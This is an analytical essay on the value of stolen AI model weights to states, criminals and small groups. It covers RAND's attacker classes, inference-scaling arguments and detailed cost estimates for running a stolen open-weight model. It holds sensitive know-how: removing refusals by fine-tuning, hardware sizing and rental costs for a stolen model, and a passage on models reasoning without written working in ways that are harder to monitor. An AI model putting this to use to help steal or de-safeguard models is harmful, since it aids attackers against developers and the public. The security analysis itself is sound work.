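# What stolen AI model weights are worth to states, criminals and small groups

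## What does a thief get with a copy of a model's weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, has many billions of them, and together with the model's design they determine what it writes in reply to any text. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights has most of what it takes to run the model, so developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) have good reason to guard it. How much a thief gains depends on what happens after the theft. A state with large data centres, a state with few chips, a ransomware gang and a terrorist cell could get very different things from the same file.

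Training produces the weights. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, split into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are each about three quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The weights then stop changing, and the developer has paid for training once, however much the model is used.

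Running a finished model is called inference. Chips load the weights, take in the user's text and calculate one token at a time until the answer ends. Each token takes a small amount of chip time, so the cost rises with use, and someone who needs few tokens pays little.

RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported one-off training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures probably understate what a thief saves, because they leave out failed experiments and staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. That sum excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well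 over $500 million.

### What the file lacks

RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes in 2024. To use them, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers the model has and where each weight goes. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

The most obvious thing the thief still needs is chips. A file of that size does not fit in the memory of a single AI chip, so the thief has to spread it across several that work together. That takes serving software, which divides the model among the chips and schedules users' requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the techniques that make this fast and cheap as assets separate from the weights. One is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Anyone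 can download decent serving software, so a thief could still run the model, but would probably get fewer tokens out of each chip than the developer does.

The file also comes without scaffolding, the code around a model that lets it run programs, search, keep notes and carry on with a task for hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list scaffolding among the methods that raise what a trained model can do without retraining, so a thief with the weights and a poor scaffold may get a weaker system than the developer's customers use.

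Copying the weights also leaves behind most of the developer's knowledge of how it made the model. The weights reveal some of this, as the same study notes, but mostly not the choice of data, the training recipe or the record of what failed. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen that idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. A thief who takes the weights gets one working model at once and can adapt it, but learns rather little about how to build its successor.

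How much it matters that the copy is frozen depends on the thief's purpose. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 work, granted that newer models make a stolen one less valuable to a country competing over economic growth, though the theft might still be worth years of progress. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing, a model that can help with it can still help after better models come out.

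### What the thief escapes

An ordinary customer uses a model without having its weights, by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back. The developer can read the traffic, block a request or close the account. A thief who runs a private copy avoids the monitoring and account bans immediately. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training. But Nevo thinks the refusals hardly matter, since a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Nevo said people learned this from the first Llama model after it leaked from Meta. Fine-tuning needs chips too, but far fewer than the original training did.

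The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also notes that thieves are not bound by the constraints developers place on a model's use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could strip the safeguards and then distribute the unconstrained model at scale. Groups with no hackers are therefore a concern too, because they could get a copy that somebody else stole, and the developer would have no way to recall it.

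### RAND's case for guarding the weights

RAND's 2024 report ranked the weights above everything else a developer might protect, for two reasons. One was that the weights bring together everything that is hard to get: the compute (thousands of years of work for a single graphics processor, in GPT-4's case), the training data and the algorithmic improvements. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need any of the three things required to reproduce them.

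The other reason was that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. The file is large, so a defender has some chance of noticing or slowing a copy on its way out. Many employees use the model but few need to read the whole file, so a developer can give the rest an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. Architecture details are harder to contain because many researchers and engineers have to know them, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

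According to RAND, a thief with the weights then needed only the model's architecture and the compute for inference, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (The report converts this to about $0.0065 "per word", which must be a slip for a thousand words.) At that price, generating a 100,000-word book costs around 67 cents, and a thief could have had GPT-4 write more than 15 trillion tokens before the running costs matched its reported training cost. In the interview, Nevo called the compute for inference "negligible" and counted it, along with the architecture and basic machine-learning skill, as "small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

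Inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same model by using more inference on each task, casts doubt on this description. It was fair for a chatbot that answers in a few hundred tokens. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now let models use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final answer, with especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The model may write out long reasoning or try a problem many times. Even if the price of a token stays the same, the number of tokens per task can rise enormously. As an illustration with invented quantities at RAND's price, a 500-token answer costs a quarter of a cent, a task that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, and a thousand attempts at that task cost $500,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the value of a stolen training method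 depends heavily on who receives it, since only an actor with chips, data and engineers can use it, and that the threat therefore varies more between actors for methods than for weights. If a model does its most dangerous work only with a large amount of inference, the threat from stolen weights also depends partly on who has them.

### Who is able to steal them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and its 2026 study reprints them unchanged. Each class describes the most resources an operation of that class can draw on.

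| Class | RAND's name for it | People and time | Budget | Who typically works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or better groups on low-priority jobs |
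| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
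| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 have state help, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop operations of that class.

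RAND puts both criminal syndicates and insiders in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. An employee who steals the weights may have no budget and little hacking skill, but starts inside the building. Nevo's arithmetic shows why insiders worry people: if 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are is only a little over a third.

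All of these figures measure the ability to steal a model. The budget column covers only the break-in, and the definitions don't count the chips an attacker could use afterwards. A lone researcher might steal a model and have nothing to run it on, while a large cloud company has the chips but presumably no team for stealing models. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, but we can't tell from that how many AI chips the country could use on a stolen model.

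### What the public record shows

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. When Meta's Llama leaked in 2023 and a model from the French firm Mistral leaked in 2024, the developers had already been sharing those weights fairly freely.

The closest case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Criminals first stole internal credentials, then came back later that month through a third-party cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the data they reached included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data, while *AI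 company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". So somebody probably has stolen weights now, but they came from a hosting company's customers. The one affected customer that Greig names, the software firm Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The attackers do not seem to have been after the weights either. 杨 describes a gang that wanted credentials for paid AI services so it could resell the access on underground markets. This is called LLMjacking, and Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen it run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges for a victim in a single day. Stolen access lets criminals run a model on somebody else's chips, while a thief with only the weights has to find chips to run them on. One gang's preference is weak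 evidence about criminals in general, but it is what we would expect if running models is expensive.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. RAND counted it among the ways to attack a model in 2024, but the original weights stay with the developer, and the copier gets a different model with some of the original's abilities.

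The lack of a known frontier theft is much weaker evidence about states than about criminals. Nevo is fairly confident about what amateurs and ordinary criminals can do, because defenders catch them in large numbers every year. A gang that wants to sell a stolen model also has to let buyers know it exists, whereas a state could run one only for its own agencies and would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Security reviews cited in the press in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic as highly vulnerable to state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds campaign, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the intruders spent about 14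 months inside US government networks and large companies before anyone noticed.

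## Why would expensive reasoning make stolen weights worth less?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, made the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). He was responding to press reports that the leading developers had got only modest gains from training runs much larger than GPT-4's, perhaps because they were running out of good text. Around the same time, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its scores on a hard mathematics test kept rising as OpenAI let it use more inference. Ord asked what would follow if larger training runs continued to bring only modest gains while the use of inference kept growing.

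He argues that if training levels off at about GPT-4's scale while inference per task grows 100-fold, stealing the weights saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, however good the results have become. That saving also shrinks, because better algorithms and chips make it about four times cheaper each year to train a model of a given quality. (At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, would cost about $1.2 million three years later.) The thief still has to pay for inference, at 100 times the old amount per task. Anyone who used the model as heavily as people use the leading commercial ones would spend much more on running it than the developer spent on training it.

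In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described this as "bring your own compute". If users have to supply most of the compute themselves, model weights are less useful both to legitimate users of open-weight models and to spies who steal weights.

### The rule of thumb and the bill

The Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of improving a model. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

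*Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

A model pretrained with 10^25 operations and given 100 times the normal inference compute should perform about as well as one pretrained with 10^26.4 operations, or 25 times as many, because two orders of magnitude of extra inference count as 1.4 of pretraining. A thief who steals the model avoids the original pretraining, but to get the performance of 25 times more, the thief must run 100 times the normal inference on their own chips for every task. In Ord's more extreme example, a model with 10^24 operations of pretraining and 10,000 times the inference performs like one with 10^27 (strictly 10^26.8).

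How much of the total bill the thief escapes depends on how much the thief uses the model. An appendix to the essay approximates lifetime compute as *ND + dNI*, leaving out the later stages of training. *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of tasks and *I* the tokens per task. Theft removes the first term, so the share of the bill it removes is *D/(D + dI)*. With Ord's round figure of 10 trillion training tokens, the shares come out like this:

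| Tasks the thief runs | Share avoided at 1,000 tokens per task | Share avoided at 100,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |

Ord's argument looks right for the case he had in mind, which is the bottom row. The top row is a problem for it, because someone with a thousand tasks avoids nearly the whole bill even after inference has grown 100-fold. Ord himself notes that a person with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the running cost became noticeable next to the training cost.

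The table also shows that the thief saves the same amount of money in every cell, the cost of one training run. Expensive inference doesn't reduce that amount, but it makes the saving a small part of a well-funded thief's budget and limits how much anyone can do with the stolen model.

### What Ord changed in October 2025

Eight months later the Centre for the Governance of AI published a revised version, Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The heading "Reducing the value of securing model weights" now began with "Somewhat", and the hypothetical plateau had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, presumably because models had kept improving. Ord also replaced the 0.7 formula with a range, in which ten times the inference can be equivalent to 3 to 10 times the pretraining, and warned that the gains often flatten out after a few orders of magnitude.

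Expensive reasoning may not make stolen weights worth less to thieves who don't need to run the model at scale. Ord's example is someone seeking information on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons. This person needs very good performance on only a few tasks and can afford to spend heavily on each. If performance rises with inference, more models can reach the level the person needs, including models that would have been too weak with an ordinary budget. Inference scaling may therefore increase this kind of misuse.

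I think enough inference can make a weaker model dangerous if misused, but it is less clear what this implies for theft. An open-weight model may become dangerous in the same way, and then nobody would have to steal anything. Ord seems to have had a similar doubt in the 80,000 Hours interview. He wondered whether an actor with a lot of compute could take a fairly small set of weights and "soup them up", but pointed out that such an actor could have trained its own model, and said he wasn't sure. His doubt applies to large states. A terrorist cell with a few rented machines can't train a frontier model, so its alternative to theft is whatever model it can download or buy access to.

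### Terrorists and states

A forum post from January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, had already applied the idea to different thieves. It first argues that relying on inference could make theft easier. One proposed defence against state hackers limits how much data can leave the data centre that holds the weights. If developers get their gains from inference, they can achieve the same performance with smaller models, whose weights are easier to get past the limit.

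Expensive reasoning makes a stolen model harder to run. The post cites a cost of around $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and predicts that terrorist groups would struggle to find the money or the machines to get much output from such a model. A state could run it, but might still lose out to a rival with more chips and electricity. The post concludes that costly inference reduces the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many actors can each do something harmful on their own, the most reckless of them decides whether it happens. If fewer actors can run the model at full strength, it is less likely that one of them will use it to do harm.

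The part about states seems sound to me, but the part about terrorists depends on the words "much output". At $3,000 a task, a group with $60,000 gets 20 tasks. That is far too few to run a company, but it may be plenty for someone stuck on a few steps of a plan. The post also expected inference costs to fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same money would buy 200 tasks a year later.

### The argument as a formula

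The disagreement is easier to see if we write down what a theft is worth:

*V = n × (b − c) − T*

Here *n* is the number of tasks the thief runs, *b* the benefit of each task beyond what the best alternative to theft would give, *c* the running cost of each task and *T* the cost of the theft. The maximum *n* is the number of chip-hours the thief's compute fleet can supply while the model is still useful, divided by the chip-hours per task. Using 100 times as much inference per task therefore multiplies *c* by 100 and divides the maximum *n* by 100.

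Suppose a state wants the model for ordinary software work, where each task brings a benefit of $50. These figures are all invented. If the model's capability is in its weights, a task costs 10 cents to run and the state's fleet can do a billion of them. After subtracting the $10 million cost of the theft, the theft is worth about $49.9 billion. Now suppose an equally good model needs 100 times the inference. Each task costs $10, the fleet can do only 10 million, and the theft is worth $390 million, less than 1% as much. Nearly all of the drop comes from the fleet doing fewer tasks. The higher cost per task removes only about a fifth of the benefit of each remaining task.

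A small group might instead spend $1 million stealing the weights to do 20 tasks, each worth $1 million to it. Expensive reasoning would raise its total running costs from $2 to $200, leaving the theft worth about $19 million either way. Even at o3's $3,000 per task, the group would pay only $60,000. The number of chips it has doesn't matter as long as they can finish the 20 tasks.

If a single task takes more chip time than the group can get before it needs the answer, *n* is zero and the weights are useless for that purpose. Expensive inference therefore protects against small groups only for dangerous tasks that can't be done without a lot of compute, and finding out which tasks those are requires measuring performance at different compute budgets. *V* is the value to the thief, which can be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

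The formula includes the cost of running the alternative to a stolen model, which Ord's argument leaves out. A weaker model usually needs more tokens to reach the same result. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with around 10^25 operations needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2. Either figure fits the older estimates behind Ord's rule.

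Under the usual training recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many weights, so it needs about three times as much compute per token. It would still match the smaller model's score with less than a quarter of the compute. This gives a thief who is short of chips a reason to steal the better model's weights, and that reason grows stronger as inference makes up more of the total cost.

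### Does more inference replace better weights?

Ruiloba Portilla's wider analysis goes against Ord's premise, which the discussion so far has assumed, that new capability comes from inference while the weights stay the same. Across the benchmarks studied, models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year period, and past some point scores stopped rising. Newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened. The best results required both a heavily trained model and a large inference budget.

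These comparisons mix models from different developers and dates, so training compute isn't the only difference between them. A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times the training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained as much or more on some easier tests. But on the hard tasks that would motivate someone to steal a frontier model, better weights seem to make inference more productive, which makes the two closer to complements than substitutes.

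Ord was aware of part of this. He wrote that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might not be able to use most of it. He also told 80,000 Hours that models lose coherence when their reasoning gets ten times longer, unless the developer uses a lot of reinforcement learning to prevent it. The results of that training are in the weights, so a thief who steals a model that can reason usefully for millions of tokens gets that ability and pays only to run it.

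### Has training plateaued?

Progress in pretraining had more or less stalled when Ord wrote, at least at OpenAI. The best public evidence is the measurements that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), which give the log-perplexity of models straight after pretraining. To calculate log-perplexity, you take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. This means the typical probability given to the right token (a geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

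Most of that improvement is recent. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's equivalent measure also falls over time, according to figures its chief science officer published in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

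The OpenAI curve may be unreliable, because it rests on a small amount of test data from OpenAI's own code, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this. A forum user offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This seems plausible to me. It matters a lot for predicting 2027 but much less for the value of stolen weights, since a catch-up also puts more capability into the weights file.

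The scores also don't show how much compute went into training. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training operations instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods, though a thief who takes the weights benefits from both. Ord's argument depends on the weights themselves no longer improving, but they kept improving in 2026.

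### Reasoning that moves into the weights

Developers can also spend inference during training, and a thief who steals the weights doesn't have to pay for it. Ord's essay gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. A network suggested moves for each position. A search procedure then called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves but used much more computation. DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle.

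After 40 days of training, the program with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best humans are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network reached 3,055. A thief who stole only the network and had almost no compute would therefore have had a player of about professional strength, because DeepMind had already run an enormous amount of search during training. But that player would have been rated more than 2,000 points below the program with search. I think stolen weights in general are similar, in that training moves some of the expensive reasoning into the file, but further reasoning at the time of use still adds a lot.

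The writer Gwern made the same point about language models in the top comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. On this view, the main purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data. Once it finds the right answer, the developer can delete the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. If a new model costs 1,000 times too much to run, the developer can keep it private and train successors on its output, bringing the cost of the same work down to 100 times the normal level, then 10 times, then the normal level. Gwern also expected search to raise scores quickly and then stop helping, after which further gains would require a smarter model.

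Ord was less sure. In the October version he wrote that expectations should be lower because nobody had yet seen a lab do this successfully with language models. Another commenter on the forum post asked where the training signal would come from outside fields like programming and formal mathematics, where software can check the answer. That objection is still somewhat persuasive for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, but less so for hacking, where an exploit either works or fails.

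### Answers without written reasoning

Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out any reasoning, as we would expect if capability is moving into the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found a slower trend, with the length of task that models can complete without written reasoning doubling roughly every year.

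The improvement goes along with better pretraining. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity after pretraining, along with some architectural changes, made OpenAI's models better at reasoning without writing it down. A forum post from December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence for the correlation. These researchers were worried about oversight, because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes. But a stolen model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning also needs fewer tokens, so a thief with few chips can get more out of it.

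How much more is uncertain, because fewer tokens may not mean proportionally less computing. The same forum post mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. If so, part of the jump from six minutes to 40 may come from extra computing per token, which the thief would have to pay for but a count of written tokens would not include.

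Long reasoning budgets also remain useful. Better pretraining has so far been less evident in what models can do when they reason at length. OpenAI's perplexity scores broke from their earlier trend in 2026, but two broad indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation suggested in December by researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier models. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model could have better pretraining and still gain less from a long budget. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, a thief choosing between two models would need to know how each performs at the budget the thief can afford, because the stronger model at a developer's budget could be the weaker one on a few rented chips.

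## What does it cost to run a stolen frontier model?

The formula for the value of a theft includes a running cost per task, and the figures used for it so far have been made up. A realistic figure combines the cost of enough chips to hold the model, which is the same for one task as for a thousand, with the cost of the chip time each task uses.

The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish how many weights their models have, so this section uses an open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, instead. DeepSeek released it in April 2026 and updated it in August. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its size as 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek put the April version about three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning, so it is a reasonable guide to the cost of running a model near the frontier, although the leading models may be much bigger.

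V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The thief's chips must hold all 1.6 trillion weights in memory, but they calculate with only 49 billion for any one token. The chip time per token depends more on this smaller number.

### Fitting the model into memory

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. V4-Pro takes 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips of 2026, has 192 gigabytes of memory according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and the usual server has eight of them, or 1,536 gigabytes. The 8-bit weights are slightly too big for one server, so the thief needs two. The 4-bit weights fit on one server and leave nearly half of its memory free.

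The table repeats the sum for DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, for Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, and for an invented model ten times the size of V4-Pro. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the chip industry.)

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | B200 servers | Weights at 8 bits | B200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
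| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 0.14 TB | One chip | 0.28 TB | Two chips |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | 1 | 1.6 TB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 1, nearly full | 2.8 TB | 2 |
| Invented model | 16 trillion | 8 TB | 6 | 16 TB | 11 |

The V4-Pro row matches what companies do in practice. Lambda, a cloud company, lists one B200 server as the smallest deployment. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most other weights at 8, so the real file is somewhat larger than 0.8 terabytes, but it still fits on one server.

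Storing weights at 4 bits seems to reduce this model's performance only slightly. NVIDIA (2026) made its own 4-bit version, which scored within two points of the original on six benchmarks. This is weak evidence about other models, because the original already had 4-bit experts and DeepSeek had trained the model to work with them. A thief who compresses an 8-bit model to 4 bits might lose more performance.

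The model also needs working memory for its KV cache, the intermediate results it stores for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache's size depends heavily on the model's design. In a common design, each layer stores two sets of eight vectors per token, with 128 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number. With the 61 layers that SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists, the cache would take 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. DeepSeek compresses it to about 2% of that, or 5 gigabytes. The free space in one server could then hold over a hundred texts of that length at once, compared with two under the common design. A stolen model with a large cache might therefore fit on one server but still be bad at running many long jobs at once.

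Renting the server is fairly cheap. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price at $7.99 per B200 chip-hour in November 2026. At that price, a server costs about $64 an hour, or $560,000 a year. The $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 attacker for a break-in would rent one for 21 months. Even the hypothetical 16-trillion-parameter model would cost $384 an hour to run at 4 bits.

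Getting hold of a server may be harder than paying for it. Sarı could confirm available chips for only 15% of B200 listings, though many listings don't state their stock. A thief would also have to rent under a false identity or find a host that asks few questions.

### Why a lone job wastes most of the server

To generate one token, the chips must read the active weights from memory, which for V4-Pro means at least 25 gigabytes. A B200 server can read about 64 terabytes a second, so in theory it could generate at most about 2,500 tokens a second for a single user. Real servers are far slower because the chips also lose time starting each step of the calculation and waiting for one another.

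Fetching the weights takes most of the time, so the chips can use each fetch to compute the next token for many users in little extra time, which is called batching. Small batches help less on mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens need different experts and the chips have to fetch more of them. Large operators get around this by spreading the experts over dozens of chips and processing enough requests at once to keep every expert busy.

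SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compare batching to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow. In one configuration they describe, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each chip's total output to about a thirtieth, from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

DeepSeek's published figures for its own service show how well batching works at scale. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* puts the average fleet at 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, an older Nvidia chip. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each server wrote about 14,800 tokens a second while generating text, but each user got only 20 to 22. At that speed per user, the day's output works out to an average of roughly 93,000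 simultaneous streams of text on about 1,800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost 11 cents per million tokens read or written.

A thief with one job has far fewer than 93,000 streams, but the separate pieces of text in a batch can all come from one user. The thief can therefore fill the server alone if the job consists of many attempts at the same problem, or many agents searching different parts of a network. A single chain of reasoning can't fill it, because each token depends on the ones before it.

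Software can speed up a job that has a server to itself. In SemiAnalysis' tests, TileRT, a program that serves one request at a time, generated 340 tokens a second with the open-weight model GLM-5 on a server of eight B200 GPUs. At that speed, renting the server for a single job would cost about $52 per million tokens generated.

### Three workloads

The cost estimates below assume that the thief runs V4-Pro at 4 bits on B200 servers rented at $8 per chip-hour. The speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, which reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second. The tests used requests with 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output. The estimates also assume that the thief keeps every server full, which takes about 28 simultaneous streams per server. They exclude the cost of staff, storage, failed runs and time spent waiting for other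 programs.

The speed is the weakest of these assumptions, so the last column divides and multiplies it by ten.

| Workload | Tokens | Chips and time | Bill | Bill if chips are ten times faster or slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 100 million | 8 chips for 2.2 hours | $139 | $14 to $1,390 |
| 1,000 tasks | 100 billion | 8 chips for 90 days, or 80 chips for 9 days | $139,000 | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
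| 100,000 agents, per day | 3.9 trillion | 28,000 chips without pause | $5.4 million | $540,000 to $54 million |

The single task would have cost $500 at RAND's 2024 rate. It takes 2.2 hours only if the thief can split it into parallel attempts. If it requires one chain of 11 million tokens, generated at 50 a second, it takes 62 hours, and the thief pays almost $4,000 for a server that is idle most of the time. Nearly anyone who has the weights could still afford that.

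The number of chips affects how long a thousand tasks take, but not how much they cost. A group with one server would wait three months for results that ten servers would deliver in nine days. At a tenth of that speed, one server would need almost two and a half years, and the stolen model may be obsolete by then.

The 100,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second and reading 400, day and night, would cost about $2 billion a year at $8 per chip-hour. Such a large order of chips would be hard to hide from the cloud companies. An organisation with its own data centres would pay much less, about $430 million a year at $1.73 per chip-hour, which is SemiAnalysis' figure for the largest cloud companies. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the total power for a B200 at about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the data centre,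 so the fleet would need about 61 megawatts.

### How far off the estimates could be

The expensive end of the range is plausible because a closed frontier model may use many more than 49 billion weights per token. A looped design, like the one a press report attributes to GPT-6 Astra, would require still more computing.

The thief's software may also run the model slowly or incorrectly. V4-Pro came with published code and a detailed report, and engineers around the world spent thousands of hours making it fast. Even so, Shan and colleagues found that on release day AMD's MI355X chips could give each user only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers improved the throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a fixed value in its code that didn't match V4-Pro's dimensions, so for over a week it could produce corrupted text at default settings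 without crashing. Thieves with an undocumented model would have to find such mistakes without help from the developer or the public.

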